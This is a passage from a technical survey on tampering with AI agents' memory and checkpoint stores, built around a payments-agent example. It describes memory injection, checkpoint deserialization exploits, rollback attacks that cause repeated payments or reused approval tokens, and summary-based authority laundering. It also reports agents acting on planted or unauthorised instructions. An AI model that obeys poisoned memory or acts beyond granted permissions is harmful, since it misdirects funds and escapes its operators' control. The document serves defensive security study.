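This comparison wouldn't catch an attacker who adds new entries with correct embeddings. Earlier attacks on vector databases generally required some knowledge of users' queries or of the embedding model. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the geometry of the embedding space instead, so keeping queries secret may protect less than it seems to.

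### How agents respond to a planted entry

A false entry does harm only if the agent acts on it. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent would, using ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that handle cryptocurrency. ElizaOS keeps the conversation history of all its users and platforms in one external database and feeds parts of it back to the model.

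The researchers targeted an agent that makes transfers on the Cosmos network. They wrote an instruction into its database to send all future transfers to the attacker's address. When a user later requested a transfer to a named recipient, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker. The result is striking because the user's request contained the correct address. However, it was a single demonstration with no success rate, and it took place on a test network, so no one lost money.

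To measure how often such attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks. They put the same malicious instructions either in outside data that the agent read while working (prompt injection) or in a summary of the agent's past plans and actions (memory injection). On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model tested, memory injection had an attack success rate of 55.1 per cent, while the rate for prompt injection was close to zero. The comparison also included Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and all four models are now old.

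CrAIBench places the false memory directly in the model's prompt rather than editing a database, so the 55.1 per cent measures how often a model acts on a false memory after a search has returned it, whoever wrote it. In the 2026 conference version, Patlan and colleagues say they didn't test direct edits to storage, because these require a more powerful attacker than the one they were studying.

The 55.1 per cent is an average over three versions of the agent's instructions. For Sonnet 3.7, memory injection succeeded about 75 per cent of the time with the default instructions, about 51 per cent with instructions that warned about risky content in memory, and about 40 per cent with instructions to get the user's confirmation before any transaction.

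Requiring confirmation also made the agents much less useful. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 122 of 135 tasks with the default instructions but only 25 when it had to ask first, presumably because nobody was there to answer. Memory injection still succeeded 48 per cent of the time. Some of the false memories included a claim that the user had approved the action in advance, which may explain why they worked despite the instruction to ask.

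The researchers conclude that models trust their own history more than outside data. The role label may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. In a sample run they print, the false memory arrives in a user-role message, while the prompt injections arrive in tool results. Developers train models to give user messages more authority than tool results. If the label contributes to the gap, agents that receive their memory as a tool result, as with Anthropic's memory tool, may be harder to fool.

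Detectors built for prompt injection were of little use. In tests on GPT-4o, the best of three, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the malicious memories. Another, DataSentinel, flagged 40 per cent of harmless tasks and barely reduced the attack success rate.

Further training worked much better. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests that came with malicious memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. This reduced the ASR from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. However, the test used only single-step tasks from the same field as the training. In the published training example, the malicious memory is an instruction to do something the user didn't ask for. Learning to ignore such instructions may not protect the payments agent from a false account number, which doesn't conflict with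 the request to pay an invoice.

Tests on newer models give mixed results. *Bad Memory* (July 2026) tested agents with malicious rules planted in their memory files. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a rule that promoted a brand and refused to follow it, but left it for the user to delete, so it remained in later sessions. GPT-5.2 never followed another rule's instruction to make an unauthorised tool call. But it didn't recognise the rule as malicious, and it moved the rule to a different file, which could make its origin harder to trace.

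*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports an attack success rate of zero for 21 frontier models, including Claude Opus 5. Those models had no malicious document to retrieve, so the result is little evidence of how they would behave with a poisoned store. *MemHarmBench* (November 2026) tests Claude Code and OpenClaw with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the agent first has to save the malicious text itself. MemMorph is still the closest recent match to an intruder in the database. Its records were written directly into the store and worked more than half the time on every model.

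### When loading a checkpoint runs code

An attacker who alters a saved checkpoint may be able to take over the software around the model, whereas altering a note can only mislead the model itself. LangGraph saves a checkpoint by converting the task's state into bytes, and it rebuilds program objects from those bytes when it resumes the task. If the loading code lets the saved bytes determine what it builds, an attacker can write bytes that make it run a command.

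LangGraph's developers have fixed this kind of flaw at least three times. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) records one from November 2025, in checkpoints saved in the JSON text format. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) records another from March 2026, in msgpack, a binary format. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) records a third, published in June, again involving JSON.

Both 2026 advisories rate the danger as medium. To exploit either flaw, an attacker must already be able to write to the checkpoint store, which in most deployments would mean that a serious break-in had happened. Neither advisory reports any exploitation. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), a fuller record of the June flaw, the flaw affected the default settings of all the checkpoint stores that ship with LangGraph and could expose secrets available to the running program. If the payments company's signing key is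 among those secrets, an intruder could go from write level 4 to level 5 by altering one checkpoint and waiting for the agent to load it.

Attackers didn't always need write access to the store. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes a second weakness, which the security company Check Point reported to LangChain in November 2025. LangGraph's store for SQLite databases built part of its query from text that a user could supply. An attacker could use this to add a fake checkpoint to the query's results, and LangGraph would load it and run the attacker's code. The fake checkpoint was never in the database, so someone who later examined the stored checkpoints would find nothing wrong.

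This attack worked only against teams that hosted LangGraph themselves, used the SQLite store and let users filter the checkpoint history. LangChain's own hosting service uses a different database and wasn't vulnerable. LangChain fixed the query in December 2025 and the msgpack flaw in March 2026. According to the March advisory, LangGraph's developers know of no practical way to exploit the msgpack flaw in existing deployments. That may be because the December fix had closed the route Check Point reported, but that route would have remained open on systems without the fix.

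According to OSV's record, operators should treat checkpoint stores as integrity-sensitive, limit who can write to them, and change credentials after any suspected break-in. For the payments company, this means protecting half-finished payments at least as carefully as the notes about suppliers.

### Rollback and the problem of genuine old entries

Rollback replaces a store's current state with an older, genuine copy. In the supplier example, the criminals restore Monday night's backup on Thursday. The restored store is wrong only because it is out of date. The agent wrote every entry in it and nobody has altered them since, so any signatures made at the time still verify. This includes the signature on the entry that gives the criminals' account, because the agent saved that entry as true on Monday.

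To detect the rollback, the company needs evidence of the store's latest state that the criminals can't also roll back. Stronger signatures wouldn't help, because the signature on Monday's entry can't show that the agent wrote a correction the next day.

An attacker can also use rollback to undo other decisions. A restored store may lack a fraud warning, contain a permission that a manager has since withdrawn, or have no record that the agent has already paid an invoice. The attacker can do this with the normal backup software, without understanding the database's format or writing anything convincing. The restore may look like routine maintenance in the logs.

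Rolling back the whole store would be conspicuous here, because the agent would lose up to 6,000 entries from Tuesday to Thursday. Rolling back only the entries about one supplier might remove just the correction. If the software never edits or deletes entries, a rollback leaves the same data as deleting the newest entries. Otherwise, it also restores old wording and entries that someone had removed for a good reason.

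The company can't simply forbid restores, because it may need one to recover from an attack or a disk failure.

### Harm from ordinary restores

Rollback can also cause harm when nobody has broken into the storage. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit the ordinary features that restore a checkpoint after a crash or let a user rewind an agent.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the money. It then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from just before the payment, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays again. A bank can normally catch a repeated request by its matching reference number, but the agent makes up a new number the second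 time, so Bob receives $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, a small open model. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without. The model and sample were small, but a more capable model might make the same mistake, because the attack doesn't depend on fooling the model, and paying the invoice is the correct next step given the state the agent was restored to.

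They also describe a dishonest employee who misuses the rewind feature. The employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager approves the request with a single-use token. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data with the same token. This worked in both attempts against a service that checked only the token's signature. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

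Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or outdated actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. Their proposed defence, ACRFence, would log irreversible actions and, after a restore, have a second model compare new requests with the log. They have not yet built it, and they acknowledge that an attacker might fool the second model.

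Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, carried out a larger study in August. Their attacker can't edit checkpoints or interfere with the restore software, but can influence what the agent reads and cause failures that lead to a restore. They demonstrated three attacks:

- In Hermes, a malicious set of instructions had the agent remove harmful code from a project and pass a security check. It then caused a failure and recommended a rollback. When the user followed this advice, the harmful code came back but the record of the passed check remained, so the agent released the project as safe.
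- In Cline, a coding agent, the user restored the agent's task history after a failure that the attacker had caused. The agent then repeated a step meant for a test mailbox. The mail service had switched to the user's real mailbox in the meantime, so the agent set up forwarding of real emails.
- In LangGraph, the attacker controlled a receipt service and made it fail just after a payment. The agent paid the same invoice twice on the strength of one approval.

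In each attack, the software correctly restored what it had saved, but the restored part no longer matched something that had changed since the save, or the outside world, which no restore can reverse. Wu and colleagues identify five forms of this problem. To see how common they are, they ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems using DeepSeek-v4, and restored a random checkpoint from each run.

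| Problem after a restore | Possible case for the payments agent | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the task needs | The note "invoice checked" returns, but the invoice file is a different version | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The task history is from after a fraud check and the supplier file is from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The supplier has switched banks since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
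| Repeating a step gives a different result | A fraud check that failed the first time passes the second time | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of something it did | The agent pays an invoice again | 2.3% |

These percentages measure hazards, cases where something that could change the task's outcome no longer matched after the restore. An attacker might not be able to exploit every hazard, but Wu and colleagues built attacks for a sample of 30 and all of them worked. The 2.3 per cent figure is probably far too low for a payments agent, because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects outside the test system, while this agent's whole job is to make payments.

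Saving more of the system helps with some of these problems. E2B, which takes a snapshot of an entire virtual machine, had no cases of the first two. It still had the other three, because a snapshot of the agent's machine can't include the bank's records.

Choosing when to save did not reliably prevent recovery errors in tests by Wu and colleagues. They tried both possible orders on 96 workflows with lasting outside effects, each time causing a failure between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded it afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically by repeating the action, which for a payments agent would mean paying a supplier twice. When the agent recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93 cases because the restored agent skipped something it had never done, which would leave the supplier unpaid.

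The bank must be able to recognise a repeated payment request. If the company's software derives the reference number from the invoice number, rather than having the model make one up, the second request will have the same reference as the first and the bank can reject it. The agent can also ask the bank whether a payment has gone through before trying again.

The writer table should also list who can trigger a restore, including by causing a failure. The lookup tool is only at write level 1, but if the agent calls it straight after making a payment, the tool can crash the agent and cause a restore that erases the record of the payment.

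## What signatures, hash chains and outside anchors reveal

In the supplier example, the payments agent saved the criminals' account on Monday and a correction on Tuesday, and by Thursday the criminals had the database password. Whether anyone notices what they do next depends on what evidence the company keeps about its entries, and where. Most of the solutions come from work on ordinary computer logs, which have the same problem. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, start from the view that nobody can realistically stop the party who holds digital records from altering or destroying them, so the practical aim is to make sure that someone else can detect the tampering.

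### From a hash to a signed chain

A hash stored next to each entry will detect changes caused by a failing disk or a careless administrator, but not those made by an attacker, who can replace the hash too.

A digital signature on each entry stops this, because the criminals don't have the private key. How much else it stops depends on what the software signs. In MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou sign the content together with the writer, time, trust level and list of earlier entries it came from, so changing any of these breaks the signature. They also specify exactly how the software turns each record into bytes, since an ambiguous format could let two different entries share one signature. The signed record has no field for the embedding.

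When a check fails, MemLineage drops the entry and records an audit event. That works well for a forged entry, but if the criminals damage Tuesday's correction, the software drops it and the agent finds only Monday's entry, which has a valid signature. The audit log would reveal the tampering, but Friday's payment could still go to the criminals. When a supplier's entry fails a check, the software should therefore also hold payments to that supplier until a person has looked.

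Separate signatures can't reveal a deletion, because a missing entry has no signature to check. A hash chain can, because it links each entry to the one before:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous link, ‖ joins the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Each link depends on every earlier entry, so deleting Tuesday's correction or swapping it with Monday's entry changes all the links that follow. The criminals could recompute those links in less than a second, so the software also has to sign each one.

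A signed chain also reveals a rollback of just one supplier's entries, because entries about other suppliers come in between. But it doesn't reveal that entries were removed from the end. If the criminals delete everything after Monday night, or restore Monday night's backup, the chain is still complete and correctly signed up to that point.

### Merkle logs

Checking a single entry in a hash chain against the latest link requires a hash for every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. Their own design allows the same check with a 3-kilobyte proof.

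It uses a Merkle tree. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, use essentially the same structure for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Their specification is also known as RFC 6962. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash is left, called the root:

leaf(e) = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ e)

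node(a, b) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b)

The different first bytes prevent an attacker from passing off a node inside the tree as an entry.

In a log of four entries, suppose an auditor has the signed root and wants to check the third entry. The log supplies the hash of the fourth entry and the node above the first two. The auditor hashes the third entry, combines the result with the fourth hash, combines that with the node, and compares the outcome with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. The payments agent's 40,000 entries need at most 16, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536, and each hash is 32 bytes long:

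16 × 32 = 512 bytes

The log can also produce a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version begins with all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. For n entries, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 17 hashes or 544 bytes here.

The payments company could do without a tree for now. The hashes for a chain of 40,000 entries total only 1.28 megabytes, which any computer can check in a moment. A tree becomes worthwhile if the software checks every entry it retrieves, or if an outside auditor wants short proofs instead of a copy of the log. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, and this agent adds 2,000 a day, so a tree would be fast enough.

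A signed tree reveals the same tampering as a signed chain and, like the chain, can miss tampering at the end of the log. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) has replaced RFC 6962 (2013), but MemLineage and MutMem V2 both use the tree from the older RFC.

A log needs a way to show that a deletion was legitimate. When someone removes an entry, MemLineage keeps the original hash in place and adds a marker to the log that identifies the entry and records the reason. An entry missing without a marker is therefore suspicious. With these markers, the company could erase a person's details from the store without leaving an unexplained gap.

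### Anchors and the time between them

Deleting the newest entries or rolling the store back to an older copy can be detected only by comparing the store with an anchor. Here, the anchor would be a recent root hash, kept with the number of entries and the time where attackers can't reach it. If attackers restore Monday night's backup on Thursday, the store won't match Wednesday's anchor, because that root hash depends on entries added after the backup.

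Entries written since the last anchor remain exposed. If the company makes an anchor every 500 writes, and the agent's 2,000 daily writes are evenly spaced, the gap between anchors is:

24 hours × 500 / 2,000 = 6 hours

An attacker who acts just before the next anchor can remove up to 499 entries, almost six hours of work, without contradicting any anchor. By Thursday the criminals are too late to hide Tuesday's correction this way, but they might have managed it if they had already had the password on Tuesday.

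Anchoring after a set number of writes works badly for an office that closes at weekends. If the agent stops on Friday evening with 400 entries since the last anchor, those entries stay exposed to tampering until it resumes on Monday. Anchoring at regular intervals avoids this. Storing one root a minute would take about 46 kilobytes a day, and a missing anchor would itself be a warning.

Anchors reveal tampering only if a person or program checks the store against them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an untrusted log operator who knows nobody will audit an event can tamper with it undetected. The payments company could have its software compare the store with the latest anchor before each payment, and have an auditor do the same on a schedule.

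### Witnesses who compare anchors

A dishonest administrator who runs the log, holds its signing key and hands out the roots could keep two histories, one with Tuesday's correction and one without. The administrator could then give the auditors a root for the first and the agent a root for the second. Each root would match the history its recipient sees.

Independent witnesses can expose this by comparing the roots they receive. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an event immediately sends the new signed root to several auditors. The auditors demand consistency proofs between roots, and the administrator can't produce one for two histories that disagree. This works as long as every root reaches an honest auditor. The company's accountants or its bank could act as witnesses, since each would only need to store a root and check a short proof.

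*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) relies on the users themselves as witnesses to tampering. It aims to let programmers keep shared files on a server that nobody has to trust. One motivation was a 2003 break-in at the Debian software project, after which administrators froze development for several days while they checked for damage by hand.

In the simplest version of SUNDR, each user signs every operation together with the complete history before it. The server can't forge an operation, but it can hide one user's latest change from another. The two users then sign different histories, and the server must permanently hide each user's later operations from the other, because seeing one would reveal the attack. Li and colleagues call this guarantee fork consistency and prove that their protocol provides it.

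The server can still discard a user's change after that user goes offline and before another arrives. The second user will see nothing wrong if they don't know the first was there. An agent can miss the loss of its own changes in the same way. SUNDR assumes that users know the last operation they performed, but a language model keeps nothing between calls. The agent's software therefore has to store the number of the last entry outside the database.

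Li and colleagues limit the attack with a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its updates know that the server can't have separated them for more than five seconds. The box serves the same purpose as an anchor made at regular intervals.

### Which safeguard reveals which change

The table below assumes write level 4, so the attacker can change anything in the database but has no signing keys and can't alter the anchor. It also assumes that the attacker updates any unprotected hash and that someone checks the whole store. Each column includes the safeguards to its left.

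| Operation | Hash beside each entry | Signature on each entry | Signed chain or Merkle log | Outside anchor | Independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a forged entry | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Edit an entry | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Delete an entry from the middle | Missed | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Cut off the newest entries | Missed | Missed | Missed | Revealed only if an anchor covers them | Revealed only if an anchor covers them |
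| Reorder entries | Missed | Revealed only if the software sorts by a signed number or time | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Change labels | Missed | Revealed only if the signed record includes them | Revealed only if the signed record includes them | Revealed only if the signed record includes them | Revealed only if the signed record includes them |
| Change an embedding | Missed | Revealed only if the signed record includes it | Revealed only if the signed record includes it | Revealed only if the signed record includes it | Revealed only if the signed record includes it |
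| Roll back the whole store | Missed | Missed | Missed | Revealed only if an anchor is newer than the restored copy | Revealed only if an anchor is newer than the restored copy |
| Show different versions | Missed | Missed | Revealed only if a copy lacks more than the newest entries | Revealed only if readers use the same up-to-date anchor | Revealed once witnesses compare up-to-date roots |

An agent normally sees only the few entries that a search returns, so it is a strong assumption that the whole store gets checked. A Merkle proof can show that each returned entry belongs to the log, but not that the search left nothing out. If the criminals delete the correction from the database and leave its hash in the log, every entry the agent retrieves will still pass. To detect the deletion, someone has to go through the log and confirm that each entry is still in the database.

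Crosby and Wallach's log offers a more direct solution for exact lookups. It can attach attributes to entries and prove that a search returned every entry with a given attribute. The payments agent could request all entries under one supplier number and get a proof that none were left out. This wouldn't carry over directly to a search by meaning, which ranks entries by closeness and returns only the top few.

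The embedding row is conditional in every column because adding anchors or witnesses doesn't widen what the signature covers. An embedding outside the signed record can change without altering the root. Adding a hash of the exact stored embedding to the record fixes this. If the database compresses its embeddings, the signature should cover both the compressed form and the list of values it refers to, which avoids the wide tolerance that *Signed but Steerable* exploited. A vector index often has its own internal links, and an attacker who cuts them could make an entry hard to find. Periodically rebuilding the index from verified records would repair that.

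No column covers a false entry that the agent was tricked into signing, such as Monday's.

### Who holds the keys

If the signing key is in a settings file on the database server, the criminals can edit Tuesday's correction, sign the new version, rebuild the log and sign a new root. The signature and chain checks will then pass, but the rebuilt log won't match Wednesday's anchor. However, the criminals can also sign new false entries dated Thursday, and the next anchor will include them.

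An outside anchor is worth having even if the company isn't sure its keys are safe, because someone who steals them can then alter only the entries made since the last anchor, or add new ones, without detection. Crosby and Wallach design for this case by treating the party that signs the log as untrusted.

The lookup tool can safely sign its results with its own key, since a forged result would still be traceable to the tool. If a developer gives the tool the agent's key to save time, whoever controls the tool can write entries as the agent.

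Entries that a peer agent needs to check should have digital signatures, not message authentication codes. If the procurement agent holds the secret key for checking the payments agent's codes, it can also forge them.

The list of public keys needs protection too, because an attacker who can replace the payments agent's public key can sign entries as that agent with their own key. After an early mistake, Ouyang and Hou made MemLineage raise an error when a writer is registered twice, so that a new key can't silently replace an old one.

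Li and colleagues advise that private keys should never be on the storage server, even in its working memory, and that the most important ones should stay offline. The payments agent signs 2,000 entries a day, so its key has to be online, but a separate machine can hold it and sign entries on request. An intruder in the agent's software could still request signatures without seeing the key. The signing machine can limit the damage by numbering entries itself and refusing to sign the same number twice, so the intruder can add to the history but can't rewrite it.

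### A recent design and its limits

Saidi's MutMem V2, from September 2026, uses many of these ideas to let an outsider check what an agent recalled without trusting the database or the search software. For each search, the system produces 13 records about the request, covering such things as who made it and with what permission, and five more for each result. A search that returns three entries therefore produces:

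13 + 5 × 3 = 28 records

The system puts the records in a fixed order, computes a Merkle root over them and signs a receipt that includes the root. If someone later removes a record or swaps two, the recomputed root no longer matches the one in the receipt.

The outsider also needs to get a fingerprint of the company's master key through a separate channel, because a forger could package false evidence with a fingerprint of their own key.

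A record like this would help an investigator who finds the right account number in the store but suspects the agent received a different one. It can't show that the search should have found something else. If an altered embedding kept Tuesday's correction out of the results, the record would accurately show that the search returned Monday's entry.

Saidi tested the checking software more than the defence. Two independently written verifiers, in different programming languages, gave the same verdict and the same reason on all 72 test cases. Outsiders would therefore probably agree on whether a set of evidence is valid, but the result doesn't measure what share of attacks the defence catches. The four tests of tampering with stored changes were run on the previous version, which passed them all. No outside team has repeated the experiments.

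Saidi also acknowledges that an attacker who replaces the evidence and every outside anchor can present "a different self-consistent world". The design cannot prevent a storage administrator from destroying the evidence either. For the payments company, three copies of the anchor therefore give no more protection than one if a single administrator can change all three.

### Signed reasoning in the message stream

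The agent's software resends the saved conversation with each request, and an intruder could edit that conversation instead of the memory store. Anthropic's check on thinking blocks works somewhat like a signed chain, since each block covers everything before it and Anthropic holds the key.

*Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), an Anthropic tutorial whose current version uses Claude Sonnet 5.5, demonstrates the check. When Albert altered the end of a block's signature, the API (the interface through which software calls the model) rejected the request. Albert then left the block unchanged but added "Thanks!" to the user's earlier message. The API rejected that request too and identified the first place where the conversation differed. When Albert turned on the option to drop blocks, the request succeeded and the response listed the dropped block.

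The documentation also implies several gaps:

| Change to the saved conversation | Result on a model that runs the check |
|---|---|
| Edit a message that comes before a thinking block | Revealed by an error or by a report of a dropped block |
| Edit a message that comes after the last thinking block | Missed, because no block covers it yet |
| Remove the newest turns | Missed, because the remaining blocks still match what precedes them |
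| Edit a message and remove every later thinking block | Missed, though Claude loses that reasoning |

Hash chains are also vulnerable to removal of the newest turns. The attack in the last row is the most serious because it works anywhere in the conversation. Albert warns developers against omitting thinking blocks but notes that the API accepts their omission. Some conversations also have few thinking blocks to begin with because Claude may skip thinking on simple requests, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*.

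The check can also lapse in normal operation. If a conversation moves to a model that can't read the earlier blocks, the API drops them for that request without an error. According to Anthropic, a router or an automatic fallback can switch models even if the developer's code doesn't. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, so after a switch from Fable to Opus, those blocks wouldn't trigger an error if someone edited the earlier messages. The response lists the dropped blocks, and the payments company should log that list and investigate any drop it can't explain.

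People who read the transcript have less protection than Claude does. Many models return thinking blocks with the readable text left empty, and Anthropic says it ignores anything a developer puts there when sending the block back. An intruder could write a false explanation for a payment into that space in the saved transcript, and an investigator might believe it even though Claude would never see it.

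The company can close most of these gaps by treating the conversation as another log. Its software would hash each message on arrival, add the hash to a signed chain, and anchor the chain along with the memory store. It would then check the conversation against the chain before replaying it. This doesn't depend on thinking blocks, so it would work equally well with models from OpenAI or Google, where an edited history may not cause an error.

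## Tracing where a memory came from and limiting what it can authorise

Suppose criminals change a supplier's listing in the directory that the lookup tool reads, replacing the supplier's bank account with their own. The payments agent looks up the supplier and notes that the directory gives this account. On Friday the agent condenses the week's notes and writes that the supplier uses this account, without mentioning the directory. At the end of the month it builds a supplier file from the weekly summaries and lists the number as the supplier's verified account.

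The agent wrote and signed all three entries, so the signatures and the log pass every check. But the account has been laundered, because the third entry no longer mentions the directory and nobody verified the account.

### How often summaries lose their source

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often memory software records a claim with more authority than its source had. They wrote pairs of histories containing the same claim. In one version the user stated it, and in the other it came only from a source with no right to decide the matter, such as an outside document. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used products. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some memories overstated a claim's authority. The remaining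 combination stored none of the unauthorised claims.

On average, the models stored 26.0 per cent of the unauthorised claims and overstated the authority of 17.8 per cent, or about two thirds of those they stored. Agents given such memories without any label took the unauthorised action 50.3 per cent of the time. In a test that required the models to store the claim, telling them to preserve its source cut the overstated share from 55.8 to 9.9 per cent, which is still high if the claim concerns a bank account.

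Laundering can happen without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a buyer with permission to order lunches and coffee from one supplier, up to $6,000. A later decision narrows this to lunches. Then a routine purchasing record lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority to change anyone's permissions, but the model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and the agent later places a $6,000 order for them. In September 2026 tests with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents acted on false permissions like this in 99.0 per cent of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the agents did so in one of 390 trials.

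The main problem was that models summarised their own summaries. With structured memory, the unauthorised action rate was 0.8 per cent when a model wrote the memory once from the full history, and 27.7 per cent when it repeatedly updated its earlier version. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three sessions cut the rate to 4.3 per cent. The payments company should therefore build its monthly supplier file from the original records, which would still include the false listing but would also include its source.

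An agent without a memory module has the same weakness. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes how coding agents lose track of sources when their software summarises a long session to make room for more text.

### How MemLineage carries a label forward

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) is designed to preserve the warning through every summary. When the agent writes an entry, the software records the earlier entries in the model's context as its parents and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new text. The entry also gets a trust label: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material and 3 for external. The signed record includes the parents, their weights and the trust label.

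The software works out the new entry's label from its parents:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here c is the new entry, p is a parent, w is the parent's weight and τ is a threshold that the company chooses. A higher label is worse, so the new entry takes the highest label among the parents whose weight exceeds the threshold. If the company labels directory listings as external and every weight exceeds the threshold, all three of the agent's summaries get label 3, including the one that describes the account as verified.

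A gate then checks each sensitive action, such as a payment. It finds the memory entries that mention the values in the request and reads their labels, ignoring any claims about sources in the model's output. The company can set rules for each value. For example, the recipient of a payment may come only from a trusted bill or a fresh request from staff. If the recipient came from an external entry, the gate can refuse the payment, ask a person, remove the entry and have the agent try again, or substitute a recipient from an approved source. The agent can still use the entry to answer harmless questions.

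In an accounts department, a forged invoice can pass for a genuine bill, so the payments company should let the gate substitute only account numbers that a person has confirmed.

### What happens when the weights are wrong

Ouyang and Hou prove a property they call Untrusted-Path Persistence. If a chain of entries leads from an untrusted entry to a later one, and every weight along the chain exceeds τ, the later entry must also have an untrusted label. The proof goes one link at a time. If a parent has a label of 2 or 3 and counts towards the maximum, its child must have a label at least as bad, and the same applies to the next child. The theorem does not establish whether the weights are right.

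The simplest way to set them is to give every retrieved entry a weight of 1. This can't miss a retrieved source, but it treats a summary as external even if the external entry contributed nothing to it. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate each parent's influence. Ouyang and Hou consider a case where this judge starts out confident and becomes less so with each summary:

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

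| Summary | Weight of its link to the one before | Label survives at τ = 0.10 | Label survives at τ = 0.30 | Label survives at τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.441 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fourth | 0.309 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fifth | 0.216 | Yes | No | No |

The fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.216. These weights match the published values for chains of one, two, three and five summaries; the fourth comes only from the formula. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 for chains of five because they tested nothing between 0.10 and 0.30. By the formula, any threshold below 0.216 would work.

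If no parent exceeds the threshold, the label is lost and the software marks the entry as trusted rather than unknown. With τ at 0.50, the monthly supplier file would become trusted because it is the third summary, and the gate would allow the payment. Raising the threshold therefore weakens this defence.

An attacker could also cause this deliberately, by getting the judge to give the external source a low score or by having the agent write an entry with no recorded parent. Ouyang and Hou show that both would work under the default settings. With τ at 0.30, an action was allowed when its external parent had a weight of 0.20, but not when the weight was 0.50. They offer a stricter mode that refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, but it also blocks a legitimate instruction that a user asked the agent to save.

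### What the MemLineage tests measured

The main test ran three kinds of attack from a script, with no language model involved.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries from a writer with no registered key | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Poisoned entries that the agent's own key signed | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| A summary that launders an external source | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |

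Each result comes from a fixed sequence of steps that always ends the same way, so the test shows that the software follows its own rules. It doesn't show how often a real model would write the summary an attacker wants, how accurately a real judge would set the weights, or what an attacker would try after failing. The test also gave every retrieved parent a weight of 1, so the decay problem couldn't arise.

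Ouyang and Hou also ran small tests with real models. In one, an agent summarised an external document in its first session and recalled the summary in its second. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, although the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate extends to 16 per cent.

The MemLineage evaluation also used six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, again with gpt-5.3-codex. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in only one case under ordinary settings. The researchers then deliberately made the agent vulnerable by having it treat records in tool results as trusted instructions. The attack now succeeded in all six cases, with or without signatures, but in none with MemLineage. The agent completed the user's own task in two cases when the gate refused the payment, and in four when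 the gate substituted an approved value.

AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, and Ouyang and Hou took the approved values from the benchmark's correct answers. The result is good evidence that the gate works when the labels are right, but it gives little evidence about whether the labels would survive months of summaries.

### Fixing authority when content arrives

Yedidel Louck argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (June 2026) that attackers can make a memory's origin look legitimate, as well as its content. The agent's own summary can lose the link to its source, a trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text, and an attacker can plant several entries that seem to confirm one another.

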